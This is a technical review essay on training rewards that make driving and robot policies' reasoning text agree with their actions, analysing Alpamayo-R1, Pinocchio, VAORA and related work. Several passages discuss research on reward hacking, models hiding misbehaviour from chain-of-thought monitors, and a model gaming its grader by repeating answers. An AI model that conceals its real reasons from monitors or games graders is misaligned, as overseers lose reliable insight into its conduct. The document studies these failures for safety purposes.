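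Cao and colleagues also found that pushing too hard for agreement can reduce accuracy. When they added the two rewards together before computing the advantage, mismatches on the puzzles fell to 0.55%, but accuracy fell to 75.3%, slightly lower than with no consistency reward. They attribute this to late training, when most attempts at a question are equally right or equally wrong, so differences in consistency dominate the advantage. In another test, they replaced their classifier with GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose language model, and trained on spatial questions. Mismatches fell to 5.95%, compared with 7.36% with the classifier, but accuracy was almost 3 points lower. More of the responses were wrong in both the reasoning and the answer (22.14% against 18.95%), and such responses can still pass a consistency check.

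A model's rationales and decisions can become more consistent without a reward for consistency. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) compared ways of training vision-language models to write a rationale and then a decision. The most consistent model had learned by imitating rationales from a teacher model that had been given the correct label. It was about 9 percentage points more consistent than the untrained model and 7 points more consistent than a model trained with rewards for correct answers. The teacher wrote its rationales to fit that label, much as developers write driving explanations to fit a recorded trajectory.

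Some evidence favors consistency rewards. *RFEval* (2026) tests language models by inserting altered reasoning and checking whether it influences the answer and whether the model's text and answer take the same position throughout. The inserted reasoning usually influenced the answer, and most failures were of consistency. If robot policies behave the same way, a consistency reward would address the more common fault, and the text would already have some influence on the motion. But the result is about language models, many of whose tasks are hard to do without reasoning, and in driving policies the text often has little influence on the motion.

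### A reward for predicting the outcome

A camera can record what a robot's action does, so a reward can depend on whether the text matches what happened. Ko, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Physical Reasoning and Task Generalization via Visual Action Outcome Reasoning Alignment*, tried this with a method called VAORA. They trained a vision-language model on PHYRE, a collection of simulated physics puzzles. They found that models trained only on success tended to write reasoning that contradicted the physics of the scene or didn't fit their own action.

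VAORA translates both the reasoning and the observed scene into a common set of symbols, so that a program can compare them. One reward is for describing the scene correctly, whatever the model does next. The rewards for matching the action's consequences enter through a product, which Ko and colleagues give on their poster for a workshop at ICML, a machine-learning conference:

r_DQN × (1 + R_collision + R_placement)

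Here r_DQN is the probability that the action succeeds, as estimated by an expert agent the researchers had already trained. The other two terms reward reasoning that fits the collisions and placement that result from the action. Because these terms are multiplied by r_DQN, an accurate account of a bad action receives little reward. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the two terms can reach 1. An action with a 10% chance of success and a perfect account of its consequences gets a reward of 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. An action with a 90% chance gets 0.9 with a completely wrong account and 2.7 with a correct one.

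The researchers report that the model generalized to new puzzles and to a different simulated environment, Virtual-Tool. According to an online listing of benchmark results, it solved 38.2% of puzzles at the first attempt on one PHYRE test set and 16.7% on Virtual-Tool. The listing has no figures for the same model trained on success alone, so these numbers don't show how much the new rewards contributed.

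VAORA's reward is harder to satisfy with meaningless text than CORA's, because the text has to predict correctly what happens in the world. But a model could still pick an action from the image, work out what the action would do, and write that down. Its text would be accurate and useful to an operator, but it would still be a rationalization. Ko and colleagues write that their training "forces" the model to learn correct physical causality, which is a claim about the model's knowledge of physics. Their poster describes no test of whether the reasoning caused the action.

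### Rewarding influence instead of agreement

Anwar and colleagues tried a reward that comes closer to measuring whether the text matters. For each prompt, the model produces 16 attempts, each with its own reasoning and output. The reward for an attempt depends on how much likelier its output is after its own reasoning than after the reasoning in the group on average:

I = log π(output | own text, prompt) − log [average over the group's texts of π(output | text, prompt)]

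This reward can distinguish policies A and B from the braking example. Suppose each policy writes "brake" in half its attempts and "go" in the other half. Policy A brakes with probability 0.95 after either text, so braking earns it log(0.95/0.95) = 0. Policy B brakes with probability 0.95 after "brake" and 0.05 after "go", an average of 0.5, so braking after "brake" earns it log(0.95/0.5), or about 0.64. However, the reward can distinguish them only when the texts vary. If the policies write "brake" in every attempt, both earn 0, and a well-trained policy should write "brake" every time in a scene with an obvious hazard.

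When Anwar and colleagues added this reward to the task reward and the monitor's verdict, the programming model stopped hacking and the mathematics model never started. In the Lean task, hacking declined but didn't stop. Monitor accuracy stayed high in programming and mathematics. This is good evidence that rewarding the relation between text and output can keep reasoning informative, even under pressure that would otherwise make it misleading. The researchers note, though, that text can carry information about an output because it explains the output after the fact or contains parts of it.

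Anwar and colleagues also tested whether a model would game the grader by repeating its answer in its reasoning. They trained a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, on difficult science questions and in some runs told it how the grader worked. With an ordinary prompt, 3.8% of its reasoning texts contained the final answer at least twice. When the prompt said that the evaluator rewards reasoning that makes the answer predictable, the share rose to 55.1%. With a more detailed description of the grader it was 26.0%, compared with 2.0% for a model given the same description but trained on the task reward alone. Anwar and colleagues consider the problem small, because a judge model found deliberate gaming in only about 1% of cases and the repetition brought little extra reward. Their formula limits the reward for repetition by giving none when the answer is likely after every text in the group, a limit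 that a plain consistency check lacks.

*Why2Speak* (2026) more directly rewards dependence on reasoning, in policies that decide whether to intervene or abstain. A correct decision gets a reward of 1, or 1.3 if the policy would have decided differently had its reasoning been cut short. A wrong decision gets 0. This gives the policy a reason to use its reasoning, but it can also create dependence that the task doesn't need. A policy that can already decide correctly before it finishes reasoning gets only 1, and it could in principle get the extra 0.3 by becoming worse at deciding early.

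### How far the comparison with robots holds

OpenAI's monitor penalizes certain content in a model's reasoning, so a model that misbehaves gains by leaving that content out. A robot's consistency check instead rewards text that matches the motion. If the check requires the text to state a movement, the robot gains by stating the movement it is going to make, not by leaving it out.

The two can therefore have opposite effects. In Anwar and colleagues' mathematics task, the misleading texts read like genuine attempts at the problem, with correct intermediate steps, but the model then submitted an answer that exploited the shortcut. The monitor passed them because it received only the problem and the reasoning. A check that compared the reasoning with the submitted answer could have caught many of them. So the OpenAI result is not a direct forecast of what consistency rewards will do, and a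 robot trained with one may well become more open about what it is going to do. A narrower risk still applies, because training improves whatever the check measures, and a consistency check doesn't measure whether the text affects the motion.

*Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* offers a way to think about the difference by sorting rewards on reasoning into those that are aligned, orthogonal or in conflict with the rest of training. In one of its examples, a model must track a coin through a series of flips while a length penalty forces it into abbreviations that a reader can no longer interpret. The penalty conflicts with the task because the model needs the words. A consistency reward for a driving policy seems to involve little such conflict. Writing "slow down" doesn't reduce the reward for braking well, so the policy is under no pressure to hide the braking. The task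 also does little to make the driving depend on the sentence.

The conflict could return if developers reward agreement and also grade what the text contains. Suppose a car speeds up to get through a traffic light, and a grader marks down any text that gives that reason. "Accelerate to keep pace with traffic" would satisfy both checks, because it matches the car's acceleration and doesn't mention the light. The policy would have left out the reason, as the programming models did, while still stating the action. Nobody seems to have tested this combination for obfuscation in a robot policy.

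Robots have one clear advantage over language models here, because instruments can measure their motion without relying on anything they write. If a driving policy outputs "slow down" and the car speeds up, the trajectory shows the mismatch. In the Lean task, by contrast, the researchers had no easy and fully reliable way to check whether a translation was honest, and had to use another language model to judge it. But a car's trajectory can confirm only that it slowed down, not that it did so for the cyclist. The stated reason is therefore the part of the text that training can distort most easily.

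Robot text is also short and often follows a template. This leaves less room for hidden reasoning, or for a plausible but misleading argument, than the long texts in the language-model experiments. It also makes agreement between text and motion easy to learn. A policy that chooses among a few dozen meta-actions only has to predict its own next movement and pick the matching label, whereas the model in the traffic cone example had to compose an explanation that fit its motion.

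## Alpamayo-R1: a driving model rewarded when its words match its trajectory

NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1, described in November 2025, is a useful test case because its developers published both a consistency reward and the results of training without it. *Alpamayo-R1* gives several reasons for adding reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning: the labelled texts contain errors, the model may memorize stock explanations, it sometimes mentions things that aren't in the scene, and its text and trajectory can disagree. In one example, the model's text called for stopping at a stop sign and then accelerating, but the trajectory stopped halfway and never resumed.

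### The three rewards

The consistency reward starts from the trajectory. Software converts the planned path into meta-actions, which describe the motion at each tenth of a second. There are seven for speed (gentle or strong acceleration, gentle or strong deceleration, maintaining speed, stopping and reversing) and seven for direction (steering left or right, gently or sharply, reversing left or right, and going straight). A parser then extracts the intended behavior from the text, and a set of rules compares it with the meta-actions:

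r_consistency = 1 if text and trajectory match in both speed and steering, and 0 otherwise

A plan to slow down and keep to the lane earns 1 if the car brakes and goes straight, but 0 if it brakes and swerves left. Text also earns 0 if the parser can't match it to a decision on a fixed list. The matching rules are unpublished, so it is unclear how strict they are. A change to the left lane, for instance, usually consists of steering left, steering briefly right to straighten the car, and then going straight. The rules have to match that whole sequence to one phrase.

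The second reward is the 0-to-5 grade described earlier. The grading model receives the last camera image, the reference and the new text. A 4 means the text describes the correct behavior and gets the causes mostly right, while a 1 means it describes the wrong behavior. The grader doesn't receive the trajectory, so its score can't depend on whether the car does what the text describes.

The third reward is for the quality of the trajectory, with three terms:

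r_traj = λ_L2 × ‖x_pred − x_expert‖² + λ_coll × [collision] + λ_jerk × J(x_pred)

Here x_pred is the predicted trajectory, x_expert is the human driver's, the bracket is 1 if the predicted trajectory hits something, and J measures jerk, or how abruptly the acceleration changes. All three terms measure something undesirable, so the weights λ presumably have to be negative.

NVIDIA's version of GRPO weights each attempt by exp(βA_i) / Σ_j exp(βA_j), where A_i is the attempt's reward minus the group's average and β controls how strongly training favors the best attempts. Every weight is positive, so the policy learns to imitate all the attempts to some extent, and the best ones most. As in ordinary GRPO, the same weight applies to an attempt's text and to the 128 tokens that represent its trajectory.

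An invented example shows how the grade can hold the words in place. Suppose that the reference text calls for slowing down, that β is 1, and that the grade and the consistency reward are simply added together. (The paper doesn't give their relative weights.) Four attempts could then score as follows:

| Text | Motion | Grade | Consistency | Total | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Slow down" | Brakes | 5 | 1 | 6 | 0.72 |
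| "Slow down" | Keeps speed | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.26 |
| "Keep your speed" | Keeps speed | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.01 |
| "Keep your speed" | Brakes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.005 |

If the policy writes "slow down" but keeps its speed, it can make its words match its motion by braking, which raises its total reward from 5 to 6. Writing "keep your speed" instead would also make them match, but would lower the total to 2. With the consistency reward alone, both changes would earn the same.

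### What the ablation measured

The researchers tested combinations of rewards on a version of the model with half a billion parameters. For each scene, they generated six outputs and scored the most likely one. A close encounter means the car came dangerously near another road user.

| Training | ADE | Reasoning grade | Consistency | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
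| + reasoning reward | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| + reasoning and consistency rewards | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| + reasoning, consistency and safety rewards | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

With the reasoning reward alone, the text improved a great deal, but the trajectories got slightly worse and agreed with the text less often. The researchers conclude that optimizing the reasoning alone can produce fluent explanations that don't translate into coherent actions. The result also suggests that the supervised model's motion depended only weakly on its text, since otherwise much better text should have led to better trajectories.

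Consistency may have fallen partly because the model's descriptions became more specific, which can make mismatches easier to detect even if the motion hasn't changed. In one scene, the supervised model described following a red car at a steady speed. After training with the reasoning reward, it described nudging right to avoid construction barriers. A steady speed is easy to match in most traffic, while a nudge to the right requires a particular movement at a particular time.

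Adding the consistency reward raised agreement from 0.53 to 0.85, and the reasoning grade stayed at 4.5. Close encounters didn't become rarer until the researchers added the safety reward, which penalizes unsafe trajectories directly. Their rate then fell to 3.7%. The table gives no margins of error, so the smaller differences may be noise.

The paper doesn't explain how it calculated the consistency score. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, a framework for testing how driving models' text relates to their actions, also note that NVIDIA hasn't published its method for measuring agreement. Averaging the consistency reward over many scenes would also give a score between 0 and 1, so the researchers may well have used the same rule for training and measurement. If so, the rise to 0.85 shows that training increased what the rule rewards, but the score would miss any mismatch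 that the rule misses. The reasoning grade definitely has this problem, because the critic that graded the final models also supplied their reward.

The consistency score could also be lower on unfamiliar roads, because the researchers evaluated these models on the full set of labelled driving clips, which included the clips used for reinforcement learning. For their other comparisons of trajectory error on this dataset, they used a held-out part.

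### Did the words or the motion change?

ADE depends only on the trajectory, so rewording the text can't lower it. ADE fell from 2.19 to 1.92 m when the researchers added the consistency reward, so the motion changed. The before-and-after examples also show this change. At the stop sign, the text already contained the right plan, and after training the car stopped and then drove on. In another scene, the plan in the text was to follow the car ahead. The supervised model drifted into another lane, while the model trained for consistency stayed in its lane.

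The unchanged grade suggests that the reference texts kept the model's words from changing much. Agreement therefore probably rose mainly because the motion changed to match the text, as the developers wanted, but the paper doesn't report how much each contributed. One could test this by pairing the new trajectories with the old texts for the same scenes and counting how many match. Changes in wording may still account for some of the gain. Text that can't be parsed scores 0 whatever the car does, so a policy could raise its score by putting the same plan into words that the parser recognizes.

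The motion also seems to have had room to change, unlike in the earlier braking example, where the reward mostly changed the words because the motion was almost fixed. On held-out clips, the small supervised model's best trajectory out of six was within a meter of the human driver's on average, compared with 2.12 m for its most likely trajectory in the ablation. This comparison is rough because the scenes and settings differ, but it suggests that the six trajectories often differed considerably and that training could favor the better ones.

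Even so, a change in the motion doesn't show that the motion now follows the text. In the third row of the ablation, the listed rewards don't include distance from the human trajectory. But the grade favors text that matches the human driver's decision, and the consistency reward favors trajectories that match the text, so together they indirectly reward imitating the human driver. The policy could learn to brake whenever its text says so, or it could learn from the images when the human driver would have braked. Either would lower ADE and raise agreement.

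A test that edits the reasoning text could distinguish between these possibilities, but the paper contains none. It presents the reward as a way to ensure that the action "faithfully follows" the reasoning, but it measures only whether the two are consistent. The design also leaves open a direct route from image to motion, which *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes as running through every layer of the action decoder.

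Reinforcement learning works on the trajectory tokens that the main network produces, but the model drives using the separate decoder because it is faster. On NVIDIA's test hardware, the decoder took about 9 milliseconds, compared with 222 for the tokens. The paper doesn't report whether agreement is as high for the decoder's trajectories as for the tokens.

### Explanations written after the outcome was known

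The rewards depend on hindsight labels, which are reference texts that people and models wrote with information about what the car had done. NVIDIA's dataset has about 700,000 clips. The researchers aimed for human-checked labels on about a tenth of the data, and vision-language models such as GPT-5 wrote the rest.

For the automatic labels, software first looked for a moment when the car's meta-action changed, for instance from maintaining speed to gentle deceleration. Like the human annotators, the labelling model then looked for causes only in the two seconds before that moment, and used the six seconds after it to determine which decision the driver had made. It ranked the causes and wrote a short explanation from those that seemed to have influenced the decision directly.

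So the labelling model fitted the text to a known action before reinforcement learning began. Suppose the human driver braked for the van in the earlier example, but the labelling model named the cyclist as the cause. A policy that writes "slow down for the cyclist" and brakes can still get the full grade of 5, a consistency reward of 1 and no penalty for its trajectory. Nobody asked the driver why they braked, so we can't tell from the labels which cause was real.

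Labelling in hindsight is still useful, because seeing the later video keeps labellers from contradicting what the driver did. Drivers can reasonably make different decisions in the same scene: at a junction, one might wait for an approaching car and another might go first. A labeller who didn't know what happened next could write "wait" for a recording in which the driver went first, and supervised training would then teach the policy to contradict itself.

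NVIDIA's researchers also took steps against bad explanations. They criticize earlier datasets for citing causes that hadn't happened yet, which the policy could never learn to predict. To avoid this, they restricted causes to the earlier two seconds. Human annotators could mark a cause as unobserved if nothing visible accounted for the decision. They also had to prefer the immediate cause over a background condition, such as a stopped car ahead over a red light further on. A second annotator checked each human label, and experienced auditors then reviewed 10–20% of them.

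The researchers evaluated the labels on 2,000 examples by having GPT-5 answer true-or-false questions about the decision, the causes and the link between them. Its answers agreed with human judgments 92% of the time. By this measure, the structured labels scored 132.8% higher on causal relationships than free-form explanations. That is a large improvement in plausibility, but the paper also lists GPT-5 among the models used to write labels, and neither GPT-5 nor the human judges could observe what the driver was thinking.

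### R&B-EnCoRe: choosing text that helps predict the action

*Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning* (Ganai, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents R&B-EnCoRe, another method with hindsight labels, which tests whether the text helps predict the action. The team, from Stanford, Berkeley and NVIDIA, starts with recorded demonstrations and collects several pieces of text for each, such as a plan, a list of visible objects, a sub-task and a short description of the movement. They randomly leave out some of these pieces to produce texts with many different combinations of them.

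They then train one network to do two jobs. As a policy, it receives the observation and produces text and then an action. As an explainer, it receives both the observation and the recorded action, and writes text to account for the action. The Stanford AI Lab blog describes the explainer as proposing reasoning for "why that action was right in hindsight". This is deliberate rationalization, but the method doesn't accept every explanation. The explainer proposes several texts for each demonstration, and each receives the weight

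w = p(text | observation) × p(action | text, observation) / q(text | observation, action)

Here p is the policy's probability and q is the explainer's. The method picks one text at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and trains a new policy on the chosen texts. Dividing by q corrects for how often the explainer proposes a text. With enough proposals, the method selects texts roughly in proportion to the numerator. The numerator is how likely the policy is to write the text without knowing the action, times how likely the recorded action is after that text.

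The top line gives some protection against text that could only come from hindsight. Suppose the policy would write "slow down for the cyclist" with probability 0.30, and the recorded braking then has probability 0.60, for a product of 0.18. Text that gives the exact braking force might raise the probability of the recorded action to 0.95, but if the policy would write that text beforehand with probability only 0.01, the product is 0.0095. The method would choose the sentence about the cyclist about 19 times as often.

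The formula also accounts for the image, because p(action | text, observation) includes the observation. If the image alone makes braking 60% likely, a text that leaves it at 60% has no advantage over other texts that the policy is equally likely to write. The researchers call the improvement from including a kind of text its information benefit, and prove that the weights estimate it. This benefit is closer to what faithfulness requires than agreement is, because a text can agree with the action without helping to predict it. But the researchers measure the benefit only while choosing training examples, and the final policy can still choose an action directly from the image.

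Ganai and colleagues report that their method improved manipulation success by 28% and legged robots' navigation scores by 101%, and lowered a measure of collision rate in driving by 21%, compared with policies trained on every kind of text at once. On a simulated robot arm, it also cut the reasoning's length by about half. When the researchers applied it to just the lists of visible objects, the share of texts that mentioned only relevant objects rose from 0.03% to over 25%. These results support using hindsight in training, but better performance doesn't show that the text controls the motion.

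On the simulated arm, the method favored short movement descriptions and sub-tasks, and tended to drop the longer versions that explained them. Once the text gave the movement, the reason for it apparently added little to the prediction of the action. An explanation that adds so little during training is only weakly tied to what the robot does.

NVIDIA's driving results are more favorable to explanations. On the harder scenes mentioned earlier, adding meta-actions alone reduced the error for the best of six predictions to 0.928 m, about half the improvement from adding the full text. On ordinary scenes without route information, meta-actions alone increased the error from 0.971 to 0.988 m, while the full text reduced it to 0.955 m. Explanations seem to help the network learn to drive, but comparisons between separately trained models can't show that any of them uses its explanation as it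 drives.

### What a fixed list of decisions rewards

NVIDIA's labellers had to choose decisions from a fixed list, which makes the text much easier to check. Each label contains at most one of seven decisions about speed, such as yielding or following the vehicle ahead, and at most one of eight about steering, such as changing lanes or nudging within the lane. NVIDIA introduced the list because earlier datasets contained vague advice, such as "be cautious", that doesn't correspond to any particular movement.

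Yielding to a pedestrian, stopping at a red light and slowing for a speed bump are different decisions on the list, but all can produce the same deceleration. If the check compares only the movement, the policy can confuse them and still earn the consistency reward. A sensible text can also lose the reward. "Slow down if the cyclist pulls out, otherwise keep going" may be the most accurate plan for an uncertain situation, but it earns 0 if the parser can't reduce it to one decision.

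The consistency reward should therefore favor short, definite text in standard phrases. For example, "Maintain speed and keep the lane" is easy to parse and is correct in many scenes. The reasoning grade discourages the most generic text, because text must give the right causes to score 5. But the grader judges causes only against the reference, so it too favors the labeller's usual explanations. The shift toward short, standard text is still a prediction, because the researchers don't report whether the text became shorter or more repetitive during reinforcement learning.

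Speed is a separate reason to keep the text short. On NVIDIA's test hardware, the model needed 99 milliseconds for each decision, just within the usual limit of 100, and 70 of those went to writing 40 tokens of reasoning.

### Later Alpamayo models

The Alpamayo-R1 that NVIDIA released publicly differs from the final model in the ablation. According to Manalu and colleagues, the released model received only supervised fine-tuning, so outside researchers who test it are testing a model trained without the consistency reward.

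NVIDIA trained Alpamayo 1.5 with reinforcement learning. *Alpamayo 1.5 10B* (2026) describes the model, released on March 19, 2026, as "RL post-trained", which doesn't specify whether the company kept its 2025 rewards, changed their weights or replaced them. Nguyen and colleagues write that the training was meant specifically to improve agreement between text and action. NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* mentions that the company released scripts other developers can use to continue the training.

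A comparison of the two public models, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5, offers some evidence that this kind of training strengthens the text's influence. Nguyen and colleagues inserted their own text into both models while they drove on an empty road in CARLA, a driving simulator. When the text described a stopped car, Alpamayo 1.5 planned to travel an average of 0.39 m less over the next two seconds. With an instruction to accelerate, it planned to travel 0.08 m further. The effects on Alpamayo-R1 were in the same directions but three to five times weaker. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to reinforcement learning, which would mean that the reward made the motion depend more on the words, as its developers intended.

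However, the comparison can't establish this, because the models differ in other ways. NVIDIA states that the newer model is built on a different vision-language model, Cosmos-Reason2, although Manalu and colleagues describe the two as differing only in their final training. Nguyen and colleagues add that the newer model had more training data. CARLA's images also look unlike the real roads on which NVIDIA trained both models, and this difference probably made the models rely more on text than they would in real traffic.

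Alpamayo 1.5 matched its own text more often than Alpamayo-R1 in some situations and less often in others. Close to a stop sign, its speed matched its text in 95% of cases, compared with 59% for Alpamayo-R1. At a medium distance from a stopped car in its lane, its speed matched in only 13% of cases, compared with 64% for Alpamayo-R1. Nguyen and colleagues attribute such mismatches largely to timing, because the car slows early and is already crawling while the text still calls for it to slow down. The text can therefore influence the motion more strongly even when the consistency score is lower.

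NVIDIA has followed this with a much larger model, Alpamayo 2 Super, which it describes as a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model joined to a 2-billion-parameter action decoder, again with reinforcement learning after the main training. According to NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*, the model can also output meta-actions and label recordings with reasoning. Meta-actions would be easier than sentences to check against the trajectory. But if developers train new policies on the model's labels, those policies will learn their explanations from a model that NVIDIA's reinforcement learning has already shaped, and could pick up any tendency it has to give the wrong reason for the right movement.

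## Pinocchio: a learned critic that rewards consistent reasoning

The consistency rule in *Alpamayo-R1* compares the intended maneuver with the trajectory and ignores the rest of the text. A policy can satisfy it while describing a cyclist who isn't there or giving a reason unrelated to the maneuver. In July 2026, Foutter and colleagues argued that this standard is too weak. They trained a driving policy against a stricter one, which requires the steps of the reasoning to be consistent from the camera image to the trajectory. A network called Pinocchio checks this consistency.

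### Better trajectories without better reasoning

Foutter and colleagues first asked whether reasoning and driving improve together. They compared an Alpamayo model before and after reinforcement learning on 200 clips. An annotator looked at the camera image and both versions' reasoning, and judged whether the two texts differed in substance and whether each fit the scene. The researchers then computed which version's trajectory was closer to the human driver's, separately for sideways error and for error along the road.

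Sideways error fell most reliably where the annotator preferred the newer text. But the newer version often drove better even where neither text fit the scene, and in some cases where the older text was better. The older version did better only where the text had changed and both texts were wrong about the scene.

So trajectories can improve while the reasoning stays the same or gets worse. Little more can be concluded, because the researchers sorted the clips into six groups averaging about 33 clips each, and a win rate over 33 clips is uncertain by some 17 percentage points either way. They call the link between reasoning and driving "inconclusive", which seems right. The comparison also doesn't show that the motion ignored the text, since a policy could learn to carry out the same sentence more accurately. If the older version was the publicly released Alpamayo-R1, the two models may also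 differ in their underlying vision-language model.

### Faithfulness as a chain

Foutter and colleagues' planner always describes the scene first, then justifies a move in two or three sentences and picks one label for speed and one for steering. Finally, it outputs 24 waypoints, a quarter of a second apart. With the cyclist ahead, it might describe a narrow road with a cyclist on the right, explain that the car has to wait for room to pass, and choose "yield" and "lane keeping". The waypoints should then get closer together as the car slows.

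In a perfectly faithful policy, by their definition, each step depends only on the one before it:

p(text, trajectory | image) = p(description | image) × p(justification | description) × p(labels | justification) × p(trajectory | labels)

The definition requires that if someone intervenes to overwrite one step, everything after it comes out as it would from the new step alone.

Foutter and colleagues' planner doesn't meet this definition. Its vocabulary has 77 pairs of labels, from 7 for speed and 11 for steering. If the trajectory depended on the labels alone, "follow lead vehicle" with "lane keeping" would have to produce the same range of trajectories on a straight road and on a hairpin bend. The planner therefore also receives the camera image when it generates the waypoints. A more realistic standard would require the text to determine the maneuver and the image to supply the details,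 but the equation doesn't express that.

Existing policies can fall well short of even the looser standard. In one case from *When Reasoning Helps Action*, the robot-arm policy DeepThinkVLA wrote a false claim about its grasp. Correcting the claim and the accompanying intention hardly changed the planned movement, although the policy did depend on its text in the wrong-object test described earlier.

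### What passing the checks proves

Foutter and colleagues consider interventions impractical to train on directly. They use five pairwise checks instead, each of which asks whether one part of the output fits another:

- the description fits the camera image
- the justification follows from the description
- the labels fit the justification
- the trajectory carries out the labels
- the trajectory carries out the justification

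The last check compares the justification directly with the trajectory, without using the labels. The paper includes it to "close rationalization loopholes", because a trajectory could satisfy a loose label like "yield" without doing what the justification describes.

They then prove that a faithful policy passes all five checks, assuming the checks never make mistakes. In each neighboring pair, the policy produced the later step from the earlier one alone, so the two fit. The pair that skips a step also fits, because everything in the trajectory that matters to the task must have come from the justification through the labels. Every check therefore returns 1, so their product is 1.

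The converse fails, as Policy A from the earlier example shows. It brakes with the same probability whatever its text is, yet it passes every check if it also describes the scene correctly, gives a sensible reason and picks the label "yield". Foutter and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, writing that consistency "does not certify the underlying computation". Their criticism of earlier rewards therefore also applies to their own.

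The proof in the other direction is also weaker than it looks. A policy might hallucinate a cyclist, write that it must slow down, and brake only because it wrote that. Its text controls its motion completely, yet it fails the first check. A policy that turns left every time it writes "turn right" fails the fourth. The proof rules out such cases by assuming that any step that depends on the previous one also agrees with it in meaning. Without that assumption, a failed check may show only that the policy made a mistake, because the five checks measure a mixture of accuracy and agreement, and a faithful policy can lack both.

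### How the critic learned to judge

The critic needed examples of consistent and inconsistent reasoning, so the researchers assembled 40,000 records in four equal groups. The first group held explanations that Google's Gemini wrote for recorded drives. The second held the planner's own outputs after supervised fine-tuning. For the third, a program replaced one part of each record with the corresponding part of another. For the fourth, Gemini introduced a single subtle contradiction into each record. Gemini 3.1 Pro then judged all the records on the five checks, using the camera image, a plot of the trajectory from above and a chart of the car's speed.

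Pinocchio is a much smaller vision-language model, with about 4 billion parameters, fine-tuned to output "consistent" or "inconsistent" for one pair at a time. Its balanced accuracy on 250 held-out records was 0.87. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on consistent and inconsistent examples, so guessing would score 0.5. Pinocchio scored highest on checking whether labels fit the justification (0.94) and lowest on checking the justification's premises (0.78) and the scene description (0.81). These figures all measure agreement with Gemini.

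Four people labelled 100 of the records to test whether Gemini was suited to that role. Gemini agreed with the majority in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the check. These figures exclude ties, which were the hardest cases and made up a tenth of the records for the scene description. On that check, one annotator agreed with the other three only slightly more often than chance, so the human labels for it are rather unreliable.

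Gemini's prompt differs from the theory in two places. In the theory, the justification has to follow from the scene description, but the prompt tells Gemini to ignore the description and judge the justification against the camera image. A justification unrelated to the description can therefore pass, as long as both fit the image.

The prompt also makes it easy for vague text to pass. A justification counts as consistent with the trajectory if it makes no specific claim about the car's movement, and as consistent with the labels unless it openly contradicts them. "The car proceeds with care given the conditions ahead" would probably pass both checks. Training on these verdicts gives a policy an incentive to write less specific justifications. The paper doesn't report whether the policy's justifications became vaguer.

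### What the reward can change

For training, the researchers added three rewards with equal weight:

r = −ADE + Σ log P(consistent) + r_format

The sum runs over the five checks, P is the probability Pinocchio gives to "consistent", and the last term is +1 for output in the right structure and −10 otherwise. Because of the logarithm, one bad failure outweighs several good results. If Pinocchio gives all five pairs a probability of 0.9, the sum is −0.53. If one of them drops to 0.05, it is −3.42. The same total includes trajectory error in meters, so that single failure lowers it as much as an extra 2.9 m of error would. The policies trained with a trajectory reward are off by a little over 4 m on average, so the consistency term can have a large effect on the reward.

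As in the other systems that use GRPO, the reward updates the text tokens along with the waypoints. Three of the five checks involve only the image and the text, so the policy can satisfy them only by changing its words. The other two involve the trajectory, so the policy can satisfy them by changing either its words or its motion. For example, the justification might argue for braking while the car keeps its speed. If the human driver braked, the ADE term also favors braking, and the motion should change. If the human driver kept going, the easiest solution is to change the justification.

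This training lets the text change more than NVIDIA's did. *Alpamayo-R1* graded each text against a reference, which kept the words close to what the labeller had written. Pinocchio uses no reference text, and the researchers also left out the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. The checks on description and justification tie the text to the image, but they allow any account of the image that Pinocchio accepts.

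### Results on German roads

The researchers trained on about 100,000 American scenes and tested on roughly 20,000 German ones. They compared Pinocchio with supervised training alone and with four other rewards. Gemini scored every policy for consistency, using the same prompt it had used for labelling.

| Training | ADE | All five checks | Description fits image | Trajectory fits labels | Trajectory fits justification |
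|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 6.117 m | 27.7% | 48.0% | 60.1% | 43.2% |
| Trajectory reward only | 4.169 m | 43.4% | 51.7% | 73.6% | 59.1% |
| Text graded against a reference | 4.282 m | 57.5% | 76.9% | 78.3% | 64.8% |
| Text must raise trajectory's probability | 5.546 m | 25.0% | 45.7% | 51.6% | 38.0% |
| Counterfactual swaps | 4.196 m | 43.9% | 55.6% | 73.4% | 58.3% |
| Pinocchio | 4.324 m | 61.4% | 69.2% | 82.5% | 71.1% |

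Pinocchio had the highest overall consistency, 18 points above the trajectory reward alone, but its trajectory error was about 4% higher. On held-out American scenes, the order at the top was the same, with 64.8% for Pinocchio, 62.4% for the graded text and 47.4% for the trajectory reward. There were too many scenes for sampling noise to explain a gap of a few points, though repeating the training might give somewhat different figures.

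The grading baseline used an off-the-shelf copy of the model that Pinocchio was built from, with NVIDIA's 0-to-5 grading prompt, and scored only how well the policy's reasoning matched the reference. Surprisingly, it still gained 29.8 points over supervised training, compared with Pinocchio's 33.7. Agreement between trajectory and labels also rose, from 60.1% to 78.3%. This would be expected if text and motion can come to agree by both moving closer to the same recorded drive, without either depending on the other.

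Compared with the trajectory reward alone, Pinocchio's largest gain was 17.5 points on whether the description fits the image. This gain in accuracy is useful, but it doesn't concern the connection between text and motion. Pinocchio also gained 8.9 and 12.0 points on the two checks that involve the trajectory, though the paper doesn't say how much of this came from changes in the text. In NVIDIA's ablation, adding a consistency reward reduced trajectory error, which showed that the motion had improved. With Pinocchio, trajectory error rose slightly, so it doesn't provide the same evidence of better motion.

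The baseline with counterfactual swaps comes closest to rewarding faithfulness itself. For each output, the researchers replaced the reasoning with five texts from other examples that had different labels, and measured how likely the policy's original trajectory was after each:

r_swap = tanh(10 × [p(trajectory | own text, image) − average p(trajectory | swapped text, image)])

Here p is the typical probability of a waypoint, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. Policy A, which brakes regardless of its text, earns 0, while Policy B, which follows its text, earns close to 1.

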